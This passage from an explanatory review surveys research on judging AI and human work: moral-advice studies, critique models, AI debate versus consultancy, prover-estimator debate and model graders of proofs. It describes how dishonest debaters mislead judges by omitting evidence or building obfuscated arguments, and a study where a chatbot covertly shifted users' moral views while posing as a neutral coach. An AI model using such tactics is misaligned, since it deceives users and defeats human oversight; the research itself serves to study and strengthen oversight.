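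Some of those readers were academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, who might notice flaws that others miss. They chose GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. By 2023, readers no longer clearly preferred a well-known ethicist's advice to a machine's. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are long out of date, though, so these results don't show how current models compare with Appiah.

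People can also find advice useful for reasons other than its being right. On four dilemmas in the later main experiment, fewer people chose the AI after reading its advice than had said beforehand that they would rather consult an AI. These dilemmas were fairly unemotional, such as whether to move somebody's unattended beach gear. Appiah had told the reader what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

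### Believing that a machine wrote it

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, tested even older models from the GPT-3.5 family. Each of their 230 participants judged about 45 answers to dilemmas, some by people and some by a model. For each answer, participants guessed the source and said whether they agreed with its yes-or-no verdict and its reasons. They guessed the source correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for a newer one.

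Participants agreed more with people on everyday matters, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. They agreed more with the models on *personal* dilemmas, where somebody must cause the harm directly, such as by pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. This preference was statistically clear only for the newer model. They favoured neither on *impersonal* dilemmas, such as whether to divert the trolley towards one person. The 2024 preprint, *The Moral Turing Test*, had summarised these results as a preference for the models' answers in moral scenarios generally.

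Participants also agreed less with answers they *believed* a model had written, regardless of who wrote them. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. But participants weren't assigned these beliefs, so the same result could also have arisen if they decided that a model had written an answer because they disliked it.

Meincke and colleagues' main experiment avoids this problem because they decided at random which of their 642 participants saw labels. Participants preferred GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time without labels and 46.8% with them, so knowing the source reduced support for the AI. A third group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather consult a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT, and they chose the AI 27% of the time. Reading the advice may have persuaded many people to favor the AI, but some of the gap between 27% and the 46.8% in the labeled group could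 come from the change of question, because the third group chose an adviser while the others chose the more useful of two texts.

### What a rating measures

A reader who calls moral advice good may mean that it seems thoughtful, that its verdict is right, or that its reasons support the verdict. Suppose a model advises against reporting a friend's small tax fraud because friendship rests on trust, and it is always wrong to betray a trust. The answer is eloquent, and a reader who never wanted to report the friend will like the verdict. But the reason is bad, because it would also forbid reporting a friend who was poisoning someone.

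A clumsy, misspelled reply might reach the same verdict on the grounds that the friend would probably repay the money if asked. This reasoning depends on a guess about the friend, but it is better, even to someone who rejects the verdict.

Most of these ratings mix the three together. Aharoni and colleagues asked which passage participants agreed with and which author seemed more intelligent, fair or virtuous. The answers were so similar that the researchers averaged them into a single quality score, but participants could have answered similarly because one passage made a better general impression. Garcia and colleagues asked about the verdict and the reasons separately, but then averaged the two ratings. The newer model they tested was less willing than people were to harm one person to save others in personal dilemmas. If most participants were also unwilling, they would have agreed with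 the model more often, however well or badly it argued.

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) comes closer to having raters judge only the reasoning. Raters see an abstract value and a specific rule that an AI has derived from it, and score from 1 to 4 how well the rule follows. They can do this without deciding whether anyone should obey the rule. But the top score is for reasoning that is "convincing", so raters may still give a derivation credit for sounding good.

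Some faults in AI moral reasoning show only when a model is given the same dilemma in several forms. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that language models answered moral dilemmas with "no" more often than "yes", even when the situations were logically identical. A reader who saw only one version could find the advice sensible.

### Advice with and without reasons

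If people weigh the reasons they read, removing the reasons should make advice less persuasive. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this in May 2023 with the dilemma about pushing a man off a bridge. The 1,269 participants in their analysis read a piece of advice and then gave their own verdict. ChatGPT wrote the advice in December 2022, when it would recommend either option depending on the wording of the question. Some participants saw only the recommendation, without the argument. The researchers also varied whether the advice seemed to come from ChatGPT or from an unnamed moral adviser.

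The table shows the share who then judged it right to push the man.

| Source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Adding an argument made no significant difference, and for ChatGPT the advice did slightly better without one.

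Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it included an argument (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than when it didn't (3.29). But the argument didn't change more participants' minds, so a study that collected only ratings would have been misleading about its effect.

Krügel and colleagues think people find such dilemmas unpleasant, accept the first solution anyone offers, and justify it to themselves afterwards. Participants who followed the advice attributed less moral authority to ChatGPT than to the moral adviser, but rated identical advice as more plausible when it came from ChatGPT. The researchers think these participants were compensating for ChatGPT's lower authority. Participants may also have expected less of a chatbot and been pleasantly surprised.

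The experiment doesn't show that people ignore moral reasons in general. The case for pushing is that five lives outweigh one, which anyone who has just read the dilemma can think of themselves, so participants may have learned nothing new from the arguments. Krügel and colleagues also excluded people who couldn't recall what the advice was or where it came from. Some of them had probably paid no attention to the advice, so excluding them may make it look more influential than it was. A better test would keep the recommendation the same and compare a good argument with a bad one, because only readers who weigh reasons should follow the recommendation more often when the argument is good.

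A chatbot can also be instructed to shift people's moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to act as a neutral ethics coach while secretly pushing users' ratings of an immoral act in a chosen direction. The conversations took five minutes, and the changes lasted. The chatbot raised low ratings and lowered high ones. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate the same act again, so the effect has to be measured against people who had no such coaching.

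### Whether philosophers judge better

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which people read pairs of cases shifted professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, even though philosophers have more practice with these dilemmas. For example, someone who has just rejected pushing a man off a bridge is more likely to object to diverting the trolley as well, although the order should be irrelevant. Order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

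Their 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, also tested the effect of wording. A policy that saves 200 of 600 people sounds better than one under which 400 die, although the outcomes are the same. Philosophers were no less susceptible to this effect than other academics. Being made to pause and reflect didn't help, and neither did expertise on the issues.

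Regina Rini replied in *How Not to Test for Philosophical Expertise* (2015) that the cases were familiar to the philosophers and new to most other participants, so the two groups weren't performing the same task. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but it explains less well why the order of the cases changed the philosophers' verdicts. A philosopher who merely recalled a settled view should have given the same verdict in either order, and philosophers who reported having had a stable opinion beforehand were just as susceptible to the order effect.

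In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five biases. Ethicists also showed some of the biases, but had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases.

Another reply is that philosophers are mainly good at building and criticising arguments over weeks or months, which none of these experiments measured. That seems plausible, and it suggests asking them about an answer's reasoning rather than its verdict.

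### Scoring the reasoning and not the verdict

MoReBench (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies that idea to 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with its own rubric. As Zhu and Lazar (2026) explain in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, professional philosophers wrote 10 to 30 weighted criteria per dilemma, and a model judges whether an answer meets each one. Two answers with opposite verdicts could both get full marks. For the tax-fraud question, a rubric might give points for mentioning that other taxpayers bear the loss, for considering a private talk with the friend first, and for connecting the reasons to the conclusion, and take points off for suggesting blackmail.

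In Zhu and Lazar's rescoring, 13 models got between 63% and 75%. Although Lazar also co-wrote the more sceptical *Beyond Verdicts*, he and Zhu argue that the rubrics made the models look worse than they were. The philosophers were supposed to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but many criteria combined several demands or required one particular line of argument. GPT-5.4 rewrote the criteria it judged too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes. The rewrite affected 44% of the criteria, and the average score rose from 71% to 89%.

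Looser criteria raise scores whether or not the original ones were unfair, and here language models decided which criteria to loosen. After the change, all 13 models scored between 84% and 92%, and the small Gemma 3 4B beat Claude Sonnet 4. It seems likely that the revised rubrics mostly test whether an answer mentions the usual considerations, which is easy, though small models may reason about morality almost as well as large ones. As Zhu and Lazar note, nobody has scored human answers to the same dilemmas, so nobody knows whether even the original 71% was below human level.

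Scoring an answer against a rubric shows whether it covers the points the rubric's writers thought important, but not whether those writers missed any. When models wrote rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, they included more than twice as many points missing from the philosophers' rubrics as the other way round. Nearly half of these extra points concerned framing or practical wisdom, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some may not count as moral considerations. Rubrics are also little help in judging whether an answer's recommendation follows from the considerations it raises. Zhu and Lazar concede that testing this would require checks for logical fallacies and coherence that their current method lacks.

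### What "reliable" could mean

Calling a person or a model a moral expert assumes that moral expertise exists. *Limitations of Computational Morality* treats whether it does as an open question in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether anyone can know them. The answer affects what a judge of moral advice could be reliable about.

Moral *realists* think that moral questions have right answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If they are right, a judge has a real error rate, and experiments can sometimes put a lower limit on it even though nobody can look it up. Among the participants who read ChatGPT's advice with an argument, 70% approved of pushing when advised to push and 27% when advised not to. If pushing is right, 30% of the first group and 73% of the second were wrong; if it is wrong, 70% and 27% were. Either way, about half of the verdicts were mistaken,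 assuming groups of equal size. The test is harsh because half of the participants got wrong advice by design.

*Anti-realists* deny that there are such independent answers. On one common version, a moral verdict expresses the judge's own attitudes. It can still go wrong if it rests on a false belief, such as that nobody loses anything from the tax fraud, or if it conflicts with the judge's other commitments. On this view, the 57% preference for GPT-4's advice is more like an opinion poll result than a test score, so the choice of raters matters a great deal.

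Reflective equilibrium is a third standard. People adjust their general principles and their verdicts on particular cases until the two fit together. A moral realist can use this process to look for the truth, while others hold that a verdict is correct simply because it survives the process. On either view, a reliable judge's verdicts would mostly survive, and a quick rating is only a starting point. Researchers can test part of this by showing judges the best objection to each verdict and counting how many verdicts change, but a judge with cruel but consistent values could also pass.

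## Whether critiques and debates help human judges

An objection can also help a judge before they reach a verdict. In the simplest version, a model writes a *critique*, a short comment on something that may be wrong with an answer, and the judge checks the comment instead of searching the whole answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example of a story about a king called Minecraft Steve. A model's summary set the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting is a video game, which a judge can confirm in seconds by looking back at the story.

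In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and attack each other's claims, so the dispute should narrow to something the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical debate about a large change to a program. One model says that a function returns the wrong value, and the other defends the function step by step. They end up disagreeing about which version of a library the live system uses, which a person can look up without understanding the program.

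Critiques and debates help human judges only if errors are easy to demonstrate once found. Debate also works only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones, because otherwise the judge hears two equally convincing arguments.

### Critics of summaries and code

Saunders and colleagues had workers write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other workers then listed everything wrong with each summary, reading only as much of the original text as they needed. Those who saw up to eight critiques by a model found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without help. The summaries' writers judged about the same share of objections valid in both groups (71% and 73%). But workers with critiques raised more objections, so they also raised more invalid ones, roughly 0.4 per summary instead of 0.2.

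*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, so the researchers knew which bugs a reviewer should find. CriticGPT caught many more of them than other contractors did, although those contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. They raised fewer false alarms than it did, but more than contractors working without help.

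McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a much lower rating 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. The researchers assumed that catching more errors would produce a better model, but they didn't train one to test this.

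### Sorting good critiques from bad ones

Newer critics can review whole scientific papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper and so left nothing wrong for a critic to quote.

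Litvak didn't count false alarms. Pooling the systems' reports would also pool their mistaken complaints, and somebody would have to separate those from the valid ones. *EduPanel* (2026) gives an idea of how well experts do this. They checked a model judge's assessments of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disputed 44% of the wrong assessments and 10% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. But wrong assessments seldom misled them. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing one, and the paper counts only 17% of those revisions as misdirected, or less than 4% of all the ratings.

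A shared critique can also make judges more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four people, this could be chance, but it raises the worry that people who read the same critique may overlook the same problems. The lists of possible problems shown to graders for the Open Proof Corpus raise the same worry.

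*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference in which survey respondents preferred AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The accuracy result reflects respondents' opinions, and some of them were authors rating reviews of their own papers.

### Arguments for both answers

The early debate experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 experienced writers argued for right and wrong answers to questions about long stories, mostly science fiction, and each argument came with up to three short excerpts. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds to choose between two answers, with the story open. The crowdworkers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the excerpts, and adding the arguments didn't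 help.

The arguments may have failed because neither writer replied to the other, so the group added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts, and about 72% of the time when they also had the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not significant. Recchia's chat experiment, where some participants read a case for each answer, also found no clear gain in accuracy.

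### Hiding the text from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story themselves. They saw only the question, two answers, and whatever the debaters chose to show them, including excerpts that the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. For comparison, other sessions had a single *consultant*, who argued for the wrong answer half the time and took questions from the judge.

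*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with models as debaters. For each argument, the debating model wrote 16 drafts, and another model picked the most persuasive. The table shows how often human judges were right.

| Who argued | Consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 84% |
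| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | 88% |

Khan's judges got 60% with only the question and the two answers.

Judges who can't see the story have much more to gain from debate than Parrish's judges, who could search the story themselves and had probably got most of the help they could use from the excerpts. Hiding the story also makes a genuine excerpt very strong evidence. The opponent can't deny it and the judge needs no expertise to read it, so an honest debater can often expose a lie with one quotation.

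A dishonest consultant can leave out a passage that undermines their case. Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the wrong verdicts in sessions with human consultants to such omissions. Consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than pairs of debaters did. The advantage of debate must therefore have come from letting both sides choose the quotations, or from the arguing itself, rather than from showing judges more of the story.

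The GPT-4 of 2023 probably gave no such advantage because it was bad at arguing convincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending wrong answers fooled judges 40% of the time. So consultants become more dangerous as they become more skilled, while debate may become more useful. Khan and colleagues found this pattern with model judges, whose accuracy rose with more persuasive debaters and fell with more persuasive consultants.

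That is the most encouraging result for debate, but it comes from debates about short stories, where the relevant passage can be found. Michael and colleagues also warn that their dishonest debaters may not have discovered the best ways to cheat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight games. Debate did best in those tests, but all four games failed more often as the supervised model grew stronger relative to its supervisor.

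The comparison with a consultant is also deliberately harsh, since few models in use are wrong half the time.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a topic people already have opinions about, unlike a science-fiction story they haven't read. Participants judged factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether home-made cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 with sceptical views. Participants judged a claim true or false, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then judged it again. The models could cite scientific sources, and participants could ask them questions. The study included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

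| Participants | Before and after debate | Before and after a consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

The paper's summary gives the improvement from debate as 15.2% for mainstream participants and 4.7% for sceptical ones, but these figures are the differences between the final scores for debate and consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points in both groups.

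The groups differed mainly in how they reacted to a single consultant. When the consultant argued against a correct first answer, mainstream participants abandoned it about 60% of the time and sceptical ones about 39%. Perhaps people who trust scientific authorities are easier to sway with scientific citations, but the experiment didn't test that. Among sceptics, the 4.7-point gap between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

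Debate also made people's confidence more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultancy. The debate score is only slightly better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always stating 50%.

The experiment is weaker evidence about overcoming prejudice than its design suggests, because sceptics started out almost as accurate as everyone else. Their general views had hardly reduced their accuracy on these particular claims.

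### When no text settles the question

Most hard questions don't come with a hidden passage that contains the answer. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without such a passage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The benefit depended on the task. Kenton's judges were language models, so the result is only indirect evidence about people.

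Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 participants that did not use a hidden text. The questions were about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each of whom had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with a consultant.

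The rise of 16 points exaggerates the effect, because the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. If everyone had guessed at random after the debates, accuracy would still have risen by about 9 points. The two groups' final scores also differ by 9 points, but the percentages imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people, so that difference could be chance. Still, it is in the same direction as the gaps that Khan, Rahman and Michael's human debates produced, and about the same size.

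After a debate, verdicts that participants gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts, though only about a quarter of verdicts were that confident. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of small groups, giving confident members more weight, group accuracy rose from 46% before the debates to 65% after them. Letting people discuss a debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy.

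### Flaws that nobody can locate

All these experiments used short debates. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a problem they had found in longer debates, in which people argued about physics questions before a human judge. Both debaters could know that an argument was wrong somewhere, but neither could say where. Barnes and Christiano called these *obfuscated arguments*.

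Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to call it prime can pick a number X and make two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

At least one claim is false. The honest debater has to choose which claim to attack, and choosing reliably would amount to finding the factors. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range again. If the honest debater guesses at random each time, the chance that the chosen range still contains a particular factor after ten rounds is about one in a thousand.

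The honest debater can point to the quick test, but must then prove that the test works. The dishonest debater can reply that this proof must also contain a mistake somewhere. The judge now sees two long arguments, and each debater says the other's has a flaw they can't locate. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

A judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, but the physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Barnes and Christiano explain how a debater can build a misleading one. The debater chooses a subclaim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong, argues that it supports that answer, and repeats. After many rounds, the argument rests on a large number of plausible claims, some of them false, and the debater doesn't know which. Barnes and Christiano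 give examples but don't report how often such arguments misled judges.

The honest side can't always avoid this problem by giving a simpler argument. An expert with long experience may be right to be 90% sure of a claim but unable to justify that confidence in steps a layperson can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly points out that a computation that is short for an AI model can become impossibly long when broken into steps simple enough for a person to judge.

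### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose changing which model has to find the flaw. One model, the *prover*, answers a question and breaks the argument into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, states how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of attacking any of them. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimated probability it considers wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. At the end, a person judges one small claim.

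The prover's payoff in that last round is

*s* × (outcome − *p*),

where *p* is the estimator's probability, the outcome is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not, and *s* is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the estimator says 90%. A prover who bets on "too low" gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. If claims like this really are true nine times in ten, the bet earns nothing on average. Earlier rounds have similar bets on whether the estimator's probabilities fit together, with stakes that grow towards the final human check.

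Suppose an obfuscated argument has ten subclaims, including a false one that neither model can identify. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% probability and still deny that all ten are true. The prover can't predict whether any given probability is too high or too low, so it can't benefit from the confusion.

But a dishonest estimator can also obstruct an honest prover. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one. The estimator can again give each subclaim a 90% probability and reject the conclusion, and the prover gains only 0.1 by showing that one of them is certain. The protocol therefore works only for *stable* arguments, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong, for some modest number ρ.

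An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10, because each could have only a 10% chance of being false while one of them is certain to be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A long proof in which every line matters is far less stable, unless the prover can find another way to break it down.

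The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim in its honest argument correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under both conditions, an honest prover can always secure a minimum average payoff. A dishonest prover can't profit on average, even from an unstable argument, if the estimator has somewhat more computing power. The extra computation needed grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each step, so each step must have few subclaims. To avoid approving false conclusions, the protocol also rejects true ones that have only unstable arguments.

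These results are theorems. An early version of the main one was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the researchers found and corrected the error. The theorems also assume that the human judge decides the last small claim correctly. Michael's judges read short debates with genuine quotations, but in 38% of the debates they got wrong, they had missed a clear argument by the honest side.

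## Trained models as judges

Critiques and debates help a person reach a verdict, whereas a model judge reaches one on its own. Suppose such a judge has to grade the flawed proof, from the section on contest problems, that the product of four consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 24. The procedure usually goes like this:

1. A program sends the judge the theorem, the proof and a rubric. The rubric might give 2 points out of 7 for showing that the product is divisible by 3, 4 points for divisibility by 8, and 1 point for combining the two. The program may also include a reference solution.
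2. The judge writes an assessment and ends it with a score. (A reward model puts out a score without an assessment.) If the task is to compare two answers, the judge names the better one.
3. The program may repeat the request and take the median, because the same judge can give the same proof different scores.
4. Before relying on the scores, researchers run the judge on outputs that people have already graded and measure how closely the grades match.

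By this rubric the flawed proof deserves about 2 points. A judge that overlooked the false last step would give it 7.

Any faults in the human grades carry over into step 4. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several model judges with human ratings from seven public datasets. In one dataset, people had rated answers written by Reddit users and by ChatGPT to questions from a Reddit forum. Knowing only whether a Reddit user or ChatGPT wrote an answer is enough to predict 68% of the ratings, and no model judge did significantly better. Agreement with these raters is therefore weak evidence that a judge has assessed what the answers say.

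How researchers round ratings can affect how harsh a judge appears. In a set of essays by English learners, nearly half of the average ratings fell halfway between two levels. One judge appeared to grade almost half a level too harshly when the researchers rounded those ratings up, but almost exactly right on average when they rounded them down.

### Grading university proofs

*QEDBench* tests seven model judges on proofs from late undergraduate and early graduate courses. Five models tried to solve 272 problems, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading their proofs from 0 to 1. Where possible, two experts graded each problem and a third settled disagreements. A proof needed a score of at least 0.9 to pass, and the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows three of the judges. The d′ values and two of the false rejection rates (marked with an asterisk) are calculated from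 the published figures.

| Judge | Proofs passed | False approval rate | False rejection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2%* | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9%* | 1.7 |

Llama 4 Maverick approved three-quarters of the flawed proofs, mostly because it was lenient. It was only slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3 at telling sound proofs from flawed ones.

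DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, but about one in five of its verdicts was wrong. It wrongly approved about 13% of all the proofs and wrongly rejected about 8%, so its errors largely cancelled out in the pass rate. GPT-5.2 Pro was the best judge overall, but the experts had failed about one in six of the proofs it approved.

Leniency also depended on the subject. Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 too low, apparently because they penalised proofs for omitting routine steps, which experts allow. Making a judge stricter in every subject would therefore improve its grades in some and worsen them in others.

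The judges also graded with a second rubric, which penalised the use of advanced theorems without derivation. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' fell only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had graded by the first rubric, so the scores of a judge that followed the second one closely should have correlated noticeably less with theirs. The paper concludes that more detailed instructions do little to change how a model grades.

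### What a marking scheme adds

Information about the particular problem helps much more. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had models grade 435 AI proofs of contest problems that experts had scored from 0 to 7. They varied what the judge received besides the problem and the proof. These are the results for OpenAI's o3:

| Extra material | Average error | Average score minus experts' average |
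|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

Without extra material, o3 overscored bad proofs the most, giving those that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. Ma and colleagues think it couldn't tell how much progress an attempt had made towards a solution.

Some of the improvement comes from using the same marking scheme as the experts. When the researchers substituted a different scheme for the same problem, o3's scores agreed less with the experts' scores. The experts didn't follow their scheme rigidly, but it evidently influenced them, so a judge that has the scheme can match their grades better without understanding the mathematics any better.

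The final version, ProofGrader, takes the median of five gradings by o3. Its score was within one point of the experts' score for 78% of the proofs. Two experts who graded the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. When ProofGrader gave far too much credit, the proof had often followed the structure of the marking scheme or used advanced techniques, even though its central claims were false. ProofGrader also mistook some fatal errors for small gaps in justification. It was too harsh, for example by deducting points twice for the same flaw, about as often as it was too lenient.

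Ma and colleagues tested three models as judges, and each made its largest errors on proofs it had written itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured its own proofs, scoring them 1.4 points too high on average, but o3 scored its own 0.4 points too low.

Google DeepMind's ProofAutoGrader grades proofs using a reference solution and grading guidelines. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used it to grade 840 proofs by 14 models. Its average score for each model correlated with the experts' average at 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones. In another test, models sorted single proofs into four categories without a reference solution. The best of them, o3, matched the experts only 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

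The missing reference solution explains part of the difference, and averaging explains much of the rest. If a grader's score for one proof is typically off by 2 points, its average over 30 proofs will be off by only about 0.4 (2/√30), as long as the errors are unrelated. Leniency that raises every model's score equally also leaves the correlation unchanged. A grader can therefore rank models well even if it is unreliable at judging whether a particular proof is right.

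### Disputed grades

Luong and colleagues released 1,000 proofs with human grades. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three cheap open-weight models grade them with the help of a reference solution. On a sample of 200 proofs, one of these models, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the human pass-or-fail verdict 87.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time. The sample is too small to show which is better, but grading it cost $0.32 with the first and $32.45 with the second. (A judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time.)

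Grayzel then passed a proof only if all three cheap judges approved it. This rule disagreed with the human graders on 121 of the 1,000 proofs, approving 45 that they rejected and rejecting 76 that they approved. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, regraded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing either verdict and agreed with the cheap judges on 18 (45%).

GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the cheap judges, so the people weren't necessarily wrong in those 18 cases. Grayzel concludes only that many of the disputes weren't clear-cut. Some were about whether a contest proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

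The scoring scale caused other disagreements. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and 6 was a pass, so a judge that would have given a proof 4 or 5 had to choose between 1 and 6. People had given 4 or 5 points to 32 of the 45 wrongly approved proofs.

### Checking a proof in blocks

Most model judges read the whole proof at once. The method in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) splits it up first. A model rewrites the proof as short blocks in ordinary language, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and can compare the result with the original to correct discrepancies. The model then checks each block separately, assuming that any earlier conclusions the block uses are correct. A final step picks out the serious objections. The whole check can run several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts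 it.

In one olympiad solution, a block showed that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative. A later block used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The judge caught the mistake when it compared the two claims without the rest of the proof.

The researchers also tested the method on 16 solutions from First Proof's June round, in which referees had found 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors when it checked the proof block by block and 54% when it read the whole proof at once, with about the same share of false alarms. The difference is only about three errors and could be due to chance. The researchers also left out solutions on which the referees disagreed, which may be harder to judge.

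Checking blocks also worked better on 100 research papers whose authors had later reported mistakes, but both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. Unlike Lean's kernel, a language model can misread a block or change the argument while rewriting it, so a proof that passes its check may still be invalid.

### Order and length

Model judges also respond to features unrelated to quality. The simplest test is to show a judge two answers twice, reversing their order the second time. If it picks the answer in the same position both times, its verdict depended on the order.

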